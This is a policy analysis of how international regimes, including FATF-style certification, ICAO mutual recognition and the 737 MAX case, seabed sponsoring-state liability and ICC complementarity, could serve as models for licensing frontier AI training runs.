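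Decertifying Taiwan would also be awkward because the other members would have to stop selling it AI products while still needing its chips. The import ban might even cover the chips if their makers had used uncertified AI to design them. Governments would almost certainly write an exemption, and other important suppliers would ask for one too.

A threat to withhold chips means little to China, which already can't buy the best ones. Belfield expects the agency he proposes to consist of US allies, without China. He argues that certification would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the present export controls don't. That is an advantage in principle, but he also expects both American parties to keep strongly supporting the controls, so China would have reason to doubt the offer.

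The sanction should work best against countries that import both chips and models. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that lacked an effective system for regulating frontier AI when he wrote. Keeping developers from moving to such places would make strict national licensing easier to sustain elsewhere. The sanction would do little about a leading AI power that licenses its own companies without real scrutiny.

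### The training run with three certified states

Suppose States A, B and C are all certified. A's regulator approves the 10^27 FLOP training run despite the ambiguous test results, and the IAIO has no say. A data centre operator in B confirms that the developer has a licence and starts the run. If C then tries to keep the model out, A can reply that its licensing system meets the international standard, which makes C's ban harder to defend under trade law and could leave C in a weaker position than before certification.

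C can press for a new audit of A, but at FATF's pace that might take a long time. FATF evaluated the United States in 2016 and not again until 2026. A developer could complete 31 consecutive training runs of 116 days each in ten years, and nine more in a further three-year period for reforms. An AI version of FATF would need audits about once a year, and a way to call one early.

Suppose instead that A loses its certificate halfway through the run. B already has the chips, so an export ban would have no effect. Whether C admits the model would depend on the wording of the import ban. Trager and colleagues at one point describe a rule that AI must be trained in a certified state, and B is one, so C would still have to admit the model. Elsewhere they describe a rule that covers the whole supply chain, which would keep it out. Stopping the run itself would require B's data-centre licences to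 forbid work for developers from uncertified states. B would lose the income from the run, so it would enforce that rule only if its own certificate was worth more than that income.

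## Mutual recognition of national licences: the aviation model

Under mutual recognition, a certified state gives up its right to conduct its own examination of a foreign model and accepts the home state's licence instead. International aviation depends on this arrangement, since an airline could hardly fly to thirty countries if each had to approve every plane first.

### The case for accepting each other's licences

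Mutual recognition avoids duplicate examinations. If 50 countries each examined the same 20 frontier models a year, they would need 1,000 examinations, and few of those countries have the experts to do even one properly. If they recognised each other's licences, 20 examinations would be enough. Mutual recognition also requires no new authority above the states, which should appeal to governments that fear an international veto.

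Mutual recognition also gives a state a commercial reason to regulate well. If foreign governments trust a regulator, the companies it licenses can sell abroad without further tests. A careless approval puts that access at risk, so even a government that only wants its national champion to prosper should want a credible regulator.

Every other country may copy the home regulator's mistakes. The commercial incentive may also take effect too late, because a regulator can keep a good reputation for years after its work gets worse.

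### Article 33 and its conditions

The Convention on International Civil Aviation (FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, 1953) was signed at Chicago in 1944. Article 33 obliges states to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the state where an aircraft is registered, provided the requirements for issuing them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes those standards. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) lists ten amendments to the treaty, none of them to Article 33.

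This condition covers a state's requirements, not how carefully its regulator applies them, so a state with excellent rules and a negligent examiner appears to satisfy it.

Several neighbouring articles would be worth copying for AI. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, which tells the other states (Article 38). An aircraft that fails to meet a standard must carry a list of its failures with its certificate, and it needs permission from each state it enters (Articles 39 and 40). An AI licence could likewise list any tests the model failed, and a licence with listed failures could lose automatic recognition. Article 32 lets a state refuse to recognise licences that its own nationals obtained abroad, which makes it harder for pilots to seek out lenient examiners. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to companies.

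Article 41 would transfer badly to AI. It exempts aircraft designs submitted for certification within three years of a new standard, and the same exemption for AI would cover several generations of models.

Article 33 also leaves out the type certificate, which approves a design and usually comes from the manufacturer's country. Other countries accept type certificates under separate agreements, often after a limited check of their own. The type certificate is the closer parallel for AI, since a model is a design that a company can copy without limit.

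### Who checks the aviation regulators?

ICAO reports that its audit programme had reached 187 member states by January 2025. Auditors work through standard questions about eight elements of oversight, including the law, staff qualifications, licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. ICAO publishes each state's score, which reflects how many of the applicable questions the state answers satisfactorily.

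States averaged 68.67% in the audits covered by ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which runs from 2022 to 2024. They scored lowest on resolving safety problems (57.14%), followed by surveillance (63.07%). Passing a law seems to be easier than making a company fix a problem. However, scores can rise quickly. Nigeria's rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*.

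The programme is slow. ICAO carried out 97 activities in those three years, including workshops and checks done from headquarters. At that rate, auditing every member state would take about six years, even if each activity were a full audit of a different state. States also got ten activities postponed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also checks foreign regulators itself. Under its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, it typically sends inspectors and a lawyer to a regulator for a week. They assess it against ICAO's eight elements, and failing any one puts the country in Category 2. Its airlines can then keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

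The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rica lost its FAA Category 1 rating after an assessment in October 2018. The FAA's April 2025 ratings listed Costa Rica in Category 1 again and put Bangladesh and six eastern Caribbean states in Category 2. The risk of a downgrade gives regulators a stronger reason to improve than a published score does. But the United States alone decides the rating, and few countries could bear the consequences of punishing the FAA in the same way.

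Both programmes assess how a country supervises aviation in general. Neither re-examines particular aircraft, so a regulator with a good record could still approve a dangerous one.

### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, Boeing had fitted larger engines to a design first certified in 1967. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing didn't tell pilots that the software existed.

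US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the regulator while the company pays them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several cases in which these employees failed to pass on important information. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, but didn't tell the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the crashes.

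Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result the pilot called catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not report the test to the FAA and had no legal duty to do so.

### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down, more than 20 times. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, told pilots how to respond and expected a software fix by July 2019.

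In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX fleet would suffer another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two accidents. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way as the first, killing all 157 people on board.

Regulators then acted in this order:

- **11 March.** China grounded the aircraft, and Indonesia did so later that day. The FAA notified other countries that it had no data to justify any action.
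- **12 March.** Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, France, Germany and Ireland were among those that followed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extended the ban across the EU. At 6:10 that evening in Washington, the FAA's acting head said there was still "no basis" for grounding it.
- **13 March.** Canada grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed at 3 p.m.

The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told committee staff that Boeing had called that morning to share a comparison of the two flights and evidence from the crash site. He then told the agency's acting head that they needed to ground the fleet.

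The FAA had some reason to demand evidence, since nobody had yet read the second plane's flight recorders. But its own staff had forecast more crashes, and this was the second in five months. Foreign regulators made the better decision with less information, and they didn't need a vote at ICAO to ground the planes. US airlines operated only 74 of the 387 planes in service, so other countries could keep most of the fleet on the ground whatever the FAA decided.

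### What the two inquiries found

The FAA asked regulators from nine other jurisdictions, including China, the EU and Indonesia, to join a review of how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA had delegated a high share of approvals to Boeing and knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA office in charge had too few experienced specialists, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf.

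The team considered delegation, which most aviation regulators use, compatible with safety if the regulator stays closely involved. This matters for AI because developers already run many of the tests on their own models, and a licensing office would probably have to use some of their results.

The FAA had examined the 737 MAX mainly as a set of changes to an approved aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach worked for separate changes but didn't adequately capture how they added up and interacted. Because developers keep updating their models, a treaty on AI licences would have to specify when an update, or a series of small ones, needs a new examination.

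The House committee was harsher and blamed "regulatory capture". It documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. In a draft staff survey, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much and 49% believed safety concerns would not be addressed. Democratic staff wrote the final report, so the tone may be partisan, but much of the evidence comes from the FAA and Boeing.

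A draft FAA review from February 2019 found no breach of the rules in Boeing's work on MCAS. If the review was right, foreign governments could have used the condition in Article 33 to reject the aircraft only if the rules themselves fell below ICAO's standards.

The case also weakens the argument from reputation. The FAA was the most respected aviation regulator in the world, and most of the planes went to foreign airlines, so it had about as much reason to protect its credibility as any regulator could. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the international review as a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy", but the review came after 346 people had died.

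### Europe examines the aircraft itself

EASA had largely relied on the FAA's original certification. After the crashes, it told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and examine the whole flight control system as well as MCAS. Its own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

The FAA lifted its ban on the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. Their conditions were similar, but EASA explicitly allowed crews to silence a distracting stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker and temporarily barred certain high-precision landings. The second examination therefore added fairly little delay to a grounding of almost two years. Europe could carry out its own examination because it builds large aircraft and has engineers who can judge them, while most countries had to choose which foreign regulator to believe.

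China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX and among the last to bring it back; its airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. The delay may have reflected caution, but the pandemic had also cut demand, and Beijing was in a trade dispute with Washington. A country can also use its right to suspend recognition as a bargaining tool.

### Shipping, where the owner picks the regulator

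A shipowner can register a vessel in a country where neither the owner nor the ship has any real business. That country, the flag state, then certifies the ship and collects fees. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage. A registry that tightens its safety standards can lose customers to less strict ones, so it has a commercial incentive not to.

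Port states have responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among European countries and Canada dating from 1982, inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. The member countries share their inspection results and publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on three years of inspections and detentions. Ships under a badly rated flag face more inspections and, after repeated detentions, a ban from the region's ports.

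This gives flag states a reason to be stricter, and both Liberia and the Marshall Islands have earned places on the white list. It has little effect on ships that avoid those ports, such as many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned oil.

Frontier developers are currently more like aircraft makers than shipowners, because there are few of them and they can't easily move thousands of staff to a lenient country. But they can rent computers abroad or set up a subsidiary there to hold the licence. A recognition treaty would have to tie the licence to where the company does its work, and keep some equivalent of the port inspection.

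### What recognition would need for AI

States would first need comparable tests. Two regulators can test the same model for dangerous cyber abilities and get different results because one gave it more attempts or better tools. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed that government institutes that study and test AI help write common standards. Like-minded countries could agree on safety thresholds fairly quickly, while a group including China might start with plans for responding to incidents. The main international standards bodies usually revise a standard every five years, which is too slow for AI.

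The institutes' international network has begun some of the groundwork. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, testers gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. They found that safeguards varied between languages and that automated graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. Another exercise that year tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, mainly to work out how to run such tests. The institutes published full papers on both in January 2026.

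These exercises help, but they fall far short of mutual recognition. The two models in the language tests were open-weight, so the testers could download them without a developer's permission. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, was not listed as a participant. No country agreed to accept another's test result in place of its own.

Receiving states would also need access to the models they are asked to accept. A port inspector can board a ship, but nobody can examine a closed model without the developer's permission, and the home government may object, as the US did in 2026 when it asked for models to be withheld from British testers. The treaty could give each member's institute the right to test licensed models itself without receiving the weights. It should also require the home regulator to share what it learns after an incident, as the foreign experts who reviewed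 the 737 MAX recommended that the FAA do as fully as possible.

Finally, states need a right to suspend recognition. The model air transport agreement that the FAA cites lets a government act against a foreign airline before consultation if the danger is urgent.

As an illustration, suppose 30 states can each check a licensed model and suspend recognition of its licence. If each state has a 5% chance of finding a danger that the home regulator missed, and their checks are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one finds it (1 − 0.95^30). But if each state also has a 1% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, 26% of safe models would be suspended somewhere (1 − 0.99^30). A sensible compromise would let any state suspend recognition on its own territory for a few weeks while several institutes repeat the test together. The state would then have to publish its evidence or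 lift the suspension.

### The training run under mutual recognition

State A's regulator reviews the ambiguous test results and licenses the 10^27 FLOP run. State B has to accept the licence and lets its data centre start the run. State C will have to admit the finished model unless it can show that A's requirements fall below the minimum standards, which they don't. C is concerned that A may have read the evidence too generously, but a rule like Article 33 doesn't let it object on that ground.

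With the additions above, C's institute could test checkpoints during the run and suspend recognition if it found something alarming. That would keep the model off C's market but not stop the training. B could stop the run by suspending its own recognition, though it would lose the income.

A's regulator would also have little time to reconsider. The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX in the 132 days between its two crashes, and the training run takes only 116 days. If A's regulator were equally slow, the developer would finish the model before the regulator changed its mind.

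## Responsibility of the sponsoring state: the seabed model

A state that sponsors a company to mine the deep seabed outside any country's waters vouches for it before an international body, and may owe compensation if it fails to supervise the company. This goes further than Article 33 of the aviation convention, which does not make a government pay if its regulator wrongly certifies an aircraft.

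### The case for making a state vouch for its company

A treaty binds the states that join it, but mining companies and AI developers can't join. A sponsoring state therefore promises to use its own laws and courts to make the company follow the international rules. The international body then needs no police force, and anyone the company harms knows which government had to supervise it.

A government that wants the tax revenue and prestige of a leading AI developer would also have to accept some of the risk that the developer creates abroad. It might then examine an application more carefully or refuse to sponsor the company, which seabed law allows.

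There is little evidence yet that making sponsoring states responsible works. No company has mined the deep seabed commercially, so no sponsor has had to answer for a serious mining accident. The seabed regime is still a useful model because judges have worked out the sponsor's duties in unusual detail.

### How a company gets a seabed contract

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the international seabed as the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members, decides who may explore or mine there.

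A company first needs a certificate of sponsorship from the state of its nationality. If another state or its citizens effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. The company then submits a plan of work and an assessment of possible environmental effects. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to the Council. The commission has 41 members and the Council has 36, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

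The Council can hardly reject a plan that the commission supports. Under section 3 of the 1994 Agreement, which changed the seabed part of the convention, rejection requires two-thirds of the members voting, or 24 votes if all 36 take part, and a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. One four-member group represents the biggest investors in seabed mining, so two investor states could save a plan that the other 34 members opposed. The plan is also approved if the Council doesn't decide in time, normally within 60 days.

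These rules protect companies from a political veto. According to treaty papers from the US Senate, the 1994 Agreement met the objections of the United States and other industrialised countries to the original seabed rules. A company can also challenge a refusal before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

An AI treaty that copied the voting rule would leave most of the decision to the technical commission. That could work if the commission tested models itself, but if it relied mostly on the developer's evidence, the Council would have little chance to correct the commission's mistakes. A small voting group for the leading AI states would be especially risky, because two of them could agree to protect each other's national champions.

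According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026. It hasn't finished its rules for commercial mining, and 46 countries want a pause or moratorium.

### Which state has to sponsor?

The convention doesn't define effective control. Christopher Whomersley, a former British government lawyer, examined the term in the International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control* (2023). The term could mean control by the state where the company's ultimate owners are based, or by the state that regulates the company. Whomersley expects judges to favour the regulating state, because the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did so in a case about a ship with a Panamanian flag and Spanish owners. The tribunal accepted that Panama had effective control because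 it had suitable laws on documents and safety inspections.

If judges apply this approach to mining, a company could largely choose its sponsor by choosing where to register, as shipowners do. Nauru, one of the world's smallest countries, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. If ownership settled the matter, Canada might have to sponsor NORI too. Whomersley also concludes that the term should cover practical control as well as the formal legal position, which is hard to reconcile with looking only at the regulator. In July 2026 the Netherlands suggested that the Authority adopt a standard on effective control before it considers any plan for commercial mining.

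An AI developer that licensed its models through a foreign subsidiary could use the same loophole. A treaty could prevent this by requiring sponsorship from every state where the parent company has its headquarters or its main research staff. This would also benefit victims, because the Chamber considers joint sponsors "jointly and severally" liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

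Other states can't simply ignore a sponsorship they consider a sham. Whomersley notes that they have to raise it in the Council, whereas air services agreements let a government challenge a foreign airline over its ownership. For AI, a receiving state would probably want the stronger right that air services agreements give.

### Why Nauru asked for advice

In April 2008 NORI applied to explore part of the seabed that the convention reserves for the Authority and developing countries. Nauru didn't have the money or technology to mine, so it depended on a private partner. It had assumed when it sponsored NORI that it could limit its own liability, and it later wanted to know whether that was true. Nauru argued that a country that allows mining on land generally risks only what it already has, but that an accident on the international seabed could cost Nauru more than it owned.

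Nauru proposed in 2010 that the Authority ask the Chamber for an opinion. The Council replaced Nauru's specific questions with three more abstract ones about a sponsor's duties, its liability and the measures it must take. The Chamber answered them unanimously on 1 February 2011, in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). ("The Area" is the convention's name for the international seabed.)

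### What a diligent sponsor has to do

The convention gives a sponsoring state the "responsibility to ensure" that its company follows the rules. The Chamber interpreted this as a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee. The state must make its best possible efforts, but it doesn't breach this duty merely because the company breaks the rules.

Measures by a sponsoring state that were once good enough may become inadequate as scientific knowledge grows, and riskier activities require stricter supervision. This flexible standard would suit AI, since a law written for models trained with 10^24 FLOP might be much too weak at 10^27. But its vagueness also makes it easier for a sponsor to argue after an accident that it did enough.

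The sponsoring state must pass laws and back them with administrative measures, which may include actively supervising the company. A private agreement with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders may be unable to see its terms. A government that relied on voluntary, unpublished agreements with AI developers would not meet this requirement.

Adapted to AI, the Chamber's guidance suggests that a sponsor would need at least:

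- a law that forbids unlicensed training runs, with penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company
- checks on whether the developer has the money and technical ability to meet its obligations
- qualified staff who can see the developer's test results and incident reports, and can test checkpoints themselves
- the power to stop a run immediately, including an arrangement with the data-centre state if the machines are abroad
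- courts that will hear claims from foreign victims
- regular reviews of all these measures.

These laws and measures should be in force for as long as the company holds its contract. The Chamber did not require them to be in place before the contract is signed, so a company can start work while its sponsor still has no suitable law. An AI treaty should close that gap, because a training run might be over before the sponsor's parliament passed a law.

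### Precaution, best practice and impact assessment

Besides supervising the company, the sponsor has direct duties, including helping the Authority control mining. If it neglects these duties, it is liable even if its laws are good.

One of these duties is to take a precautionary approach. The sponsor must take plausible signs of danger seriously even when there is too little scientific evidence to be sure of it. This would be the most valuable rule to copy for AI. A regulator with ambiguous test results could no longer dismiss them on the grounds that nobody had proved the model dangerous. But the rule doesn't settle how cautious to be. One regulator might ask for another round of tests and another might refuse the licence, and both could call their decision precautionary.

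Sponsors must also apply best environmental practices. The Authority's 2000 rules required companies only to use the best technology available to them, while its 2010 rules for another type of mineral deposit required best practices. The Chamber interpreted the older rules in light of the newer ones. A similar approach to AI would let the standard rise without a treaty amendment. But if every developer has weak safeguards, the best current practice may be inadequate.

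Finally, the sponsor must make sure that the company assesses the environmental impact of its plans. The Chamber found that states also have this duty under general international law, although that law specifies little about what an assessment must contain. These precedents concern environmental damage, so they probably do not already cover AI. A treaty would have to require developers to assess a model's likely dangerous abilities and the security of its weights before training begins, and to explain what they will do if a checkpoint fails a test.

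The seabed rules for emergencies would also be useful for AI. A mining company has to show that it has the money and technical ability to obey an emergency order promptly. If it can't, the sponsoring state must either make the company provide a guarantee or help the Authority carry out the emergency measures. An AI developer could likewise have to show, before starting a run, that it can shut it down.

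### Who pays for the damage?

A sponsor owes compensation only if it failed in its duties and that failure caused damage. The Chamber said that the claimant must prove the causal link. If the claim succeeds, the sponsor owes the actual amount of the damage, unless the company has already paid it.

This can leave victims without full compensation. Suppose an AI model causes $10 billion of damage abroad and its developer has only $2 billion. If the sponsor supervised the developer properly, it owes nothing and the victims are $8 billion short. The result is the same if the sponsor was careless but nobody can prove that better supervision would have prevented the harm.

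Some governments had argued that the sponsor should pay for any damage the company couldn't cover. The Chamber rejected this because the convention provides no basis for it, and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for such damage.

The Chamber's compromise makes sponsorship affordable for a country like Nauru, which can protect itself from liability by supervising well, and it gives every sponsor a reason to do so. For AI, however, causation would be very hard to prove. Victims would have to show that a competent regulator would have refused the licence or demanded a safer model, and the developer and the government they were suing would hold most of the evidence.

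A treaty could make this easier by shifting the burden of proof. If a sponsor had skipped a required test, the court could presume that the test would have revealed the danger. The Chamber mentions another solution from treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution, which impose liability without proof of fault but cap the amount.

### Why compensation may not deter a catastrophe

Even a generous liability rule can give a sponsoring state too little reason to prevent very large losses. Suppose careless supervision adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. If victims have a 20% chance of proving their case and the sponsor can pay at most $500 billion, its expected bill is only $100 million (0.001 × 0.2 × $500 billion), or 1% of the expected harm. If proper supervision would cost the country $1 billion in delayed revenue,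 the threat of compensation alone wouldn't justify it.

These figures are invented, but the problem is general. A developer can go bankrupt, and a powerful state can refuse to pay. The officials who approved the model may have left office long before a court rules. In the worst cases, there may be no functioning court or government left to arrange compensation.

If 20 training runs costing $1 billion each took place every year, a 1% levy would raise $200 million a year for a trust fund. That could pay for many claims from smaller accidents but would cover almost none of a $10 trillion loss. Preventing a catastrophe therefore depends on the sponsor's duties before and during the training run. The Chamber noted that a state can break international law by neglecting its duties even if no damage results. An AI treaty could build on this by letting other states take a careless sponsor to court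 before anyone is hurt.

### The same duties for small states

The Chamber refused to adopt a general rule giving poorer countries lighter duties. Under such a rule, companies from rich countries could have set up subsidiaries in poor ones to avoid strict supervision. The judges warned against the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", an allusion to the flags of convenience in shipping.

They allowed one significant exception. The precautionary approach applies to states "according to their capabilities", so it may require more of a country with advanced science than of one without it. For AI, this exception would invite the same problem that the general rule is meant to prevent, and a dangerous model is no safer when its sponsoring state has few experts.

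However, equal duties don't give small countries equally good regulators. An AI treaty could require a sponsoring state without enough qualified staff to use examiners from the international body, and to withhold sponsorship until they finish their review. Some small states would object that this kept them out of the industry. That is a reasonable objection, similar to Nauru's original complaint, but a state that can't supervise a developer shouldn't sponsor it.

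### A permit under American law alone

The United States never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea and isn't a member of the Authority. A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issue US companies licenses to explore the international seabed and then permits to mine it (Gibson Dunn, *US Moves to Reduce Deep Sea Mining Permit Times*, 2026).

In March 2025 The Metals Company's American subsidiary announced that it would apply under this law. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, replied that any unilateral action would violate international law, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025). The following month President Trump signed Executive Order 14285 to speed up seabed mining, and the company applied. According to Edison's *The Metals Company*, an analysis the company paid for, US guidelines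 that followed the order favour companies that have already finished their exploration and environmental studies.

On 21 January 2026 NOAA issued a rule that combines the review of exploration licences and mining permits (NOAA, *Deep Seabed Mining*). The company filed a combined application that month. It also raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Lithuania (The Metals Company, *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep Seabed Mining Application*, 2026). After finding the application complete, NOAA (2026) invited public comments and scheduled a hearing for 13 October. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

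NOAA has also certified the company's separate application to explore about 122,000 square kilometres, an early step towards a licence (*The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*). In September two conservation groups sued NOAA over its first such certification since Trump took office. They allege that the agency released none of the relevant documents, including studies of the likely effects (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Several other applications are pending.

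The Authority can't stop NOAA from granting these permits, but it has contracts with NORI and with a Tongan-sponsored company. It asked its technical commission to look for possible breaches by contractors, and both companies then sued it. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that NORI alleged a breach of due process and asked ITLOS to stop the Authority from cancelling its contract, which was due for renewal in July 2026.

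These were the first contentious cases before the Chamber, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes. The Chamber issued provisional orders in July, which PINA's *ITLOS issues landmark ruling backing Nauru, Tonga Seabed Mining contractors* (2026) presented as a victory for the companies. The Authority's Council extended NORI's contract the same month, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

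The Metals Company can therefore seek an American permit through one subsidiary while another, NORI, keeps its international contract. Nauru must supervise NORI but has no power over the American subsidiary. An AI treaty could avoid this by applying its conditions to the whole corporate group, so that a developer would lose its international licence if a sister company trained a model outside the system. This would deter only developers that needed the international licence, and a court might still require the international body to follow a fair procedure before withdrawing it.

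The Authority is partly to blame for its weak position. It adopted its first exploration rules in 2000 and was still negotiating the mining rules in 2026, which gave the company a reason to seek approval elsewhere. An AI body without finished rules would give developers a similar excuse. An American refusal to join would do more damage in AI than in seabed mining, because most of the leading AI developers are American.

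### The training run with a sponsoring state

Suppose that States A and B have joined an AI treaty based on the seabed rules. A sponsors a 10^27 FLOP training run by one of its developers, but the data centre is in B. The seabed rules don't settle what B owes, because the international seabed is outside every country. If the treaty makes B a joint sponsor, victims could claim their full losses from B, which would give B a financial reason to question A's examination.

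The international body's technical commission then reviews the ambiguous test results. If it decides by majority vote and all 41 members take part, 21 of them can recommend the run. To block the run in the Council, C would need the support of 23 other states and a majority in every voting group, so the run probably goes ahead.

A still has to take precautions, because ambiguous results are a plausible sign of danger. If it doesn't test the checkpoints, C's best hope is an urgent court order. The Seabed Disputes Chamber issued its provisional orders within about seven weeks of the announcement that NORI had sued, and the training run takes more than 16 weeks. An AI court that worked as quickly could intervene before the model was finished, if the treaty gave C the right to sue.

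The court's order might also be easier to enforce than a foreign regulator's request. Members of the seabed system must enforce the Chamber's decisions as if their own highest court had made them. Under the same rule, C could ask the authorities in B to shut down the run even if A's government ignored the order. The treaty could also forbid its members to host runs without a sponsor. B would then have to turn the developer away if A had stayed outside the treaty, although A could still let the developer train the model at home.

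## International override when a state fails: complementarity and subsidiarity

A sponsoring state that supervises a company badly may have to pay compensation, but it normally goes on supervising. An override lets an international body take the licensing decision away from the state. The state handles each application first, and the body steps in if the state does nothing, only pretends to examine the application, or lacks the means to do so.

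Lawyers have developed two rules for when a higher authority may act. Complementarity determines when the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities, may take a case that a national court could hear. The answer depends on how the state handled that particular case. Subsidiarity determines when the EU may act in place of its member states, and it allocates a whole kind of task in advance rather than case by case.

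### The case for stepping in only after a failure

Most licensing would stay national, and a government could avoid an international veto by examining license applications properly. Even a government determined to help its national champion would have reason to do so, because the international body could take over the decision if the examination were a sham. Governments do seem to care about keeping such decisions. Libya, for example, spent two years arguing before the ICC for the right to try a single suspect.

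The international body would also need fewer staff than a central licensing office. But if it took over only one application every few years, its examiners would get little practice. It might have to borrow experts from national testing institutes at short notice, and the home state might not trust them with the model's weights.

### What the Court has to find

Article 17 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* bars the Court from taking a case that a state is investigating or prosecuting, unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. If no state is acting, the Court can take the case, whatever the reason for the inaction.

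To decide whether a state is unwilling to prosecute, judges at the International Criminal Court look for proceedings meant to shield the suspect, unjustified delay, or a lack of independence or impartiality. The last two count only if they are inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. A state is unable to prosecute if its judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable, and it therefore can't get hold of the suspect or the evidence, or otherwise carry out its proceedings.

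The negotiators also discussed whether the Court should ask if a national system was "ineffective". According to the drafting history in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2014), some delegations thought this too subjective because the Court would be judging a country's whole penal system. An AI treaty would face the same choice between a narrow test that a weak regulator can pass and a broad one that governments may refuse to accept.

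### Libya: two suspects, opposite rulings

The UN Security Council referred Libya to the Court in February 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. In June the judges issued arrest warrants for his son Saif al-Islam Gaddafi and for Abdullah Al-Senussi, the head of intelligence. Libya's new government wanted to try both men at home.

The Court rejected Libya's request to keep the Gaddafi case because Libya had not shown that it was investigating the same case as the Court, and could not get Gaddafi into state custody from the militia holding him in Zintan (ICC, 2013). A majority of the appeal judges confirmed the ruling, explaining in *The Prosecutor v. Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi* (ICC, 2014) that a national investigation must "sufficiently" mirror the Court's own in both the suspect and the conduct. But according to International Justice Monitor's *ICC Appeals Chamber Confirms Admissibility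 of Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi Case* (2014), Judge Song thought that Libya was investigating the same case and lost only because it did not have custody of him. Judge Usacka dissented, partly because she thought the "same conduct" test did not fit Article 17.

Al-Senussi was in a government-controlled prison, and the Court let Libya try him. The judges acknowledged that he had no lawyer, Libya had no working witness protection programme and the country was dangerous for court officials. But they saw no sign that Libya was trying to shield him (ICC 2013). His lawyers appealed, arguing that he would be sentenced to death after an unfair trial. The appeal judges replied that unwillingness generally means a sham that protects the suspect. Unfairness to the suspect is not enough, they said, unless it is so extreme that the trial no longer offers any genuine justice.

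The Court therefore steps in mainly when a state is too lenient. An AI treaty could copy this by letting the international body review approvals but not refusals. A developer whose own government refused it a licence for political reasons would have to go to the national courts, but the international body would have less power to abuse.

The Court's victory in the Gaddafi case achieved very little. Libya never surrendered him, the militia announced his release under an amnesty in 2017, and unidentified attackers killed him on 3 February 2026. JusticeInfo's account of the case, *Gaddafi's death, the last nail in an ICC coffin*, includes the criticism that the Security Council referred Libya to the Court but failed to press the authorities to hand him over.

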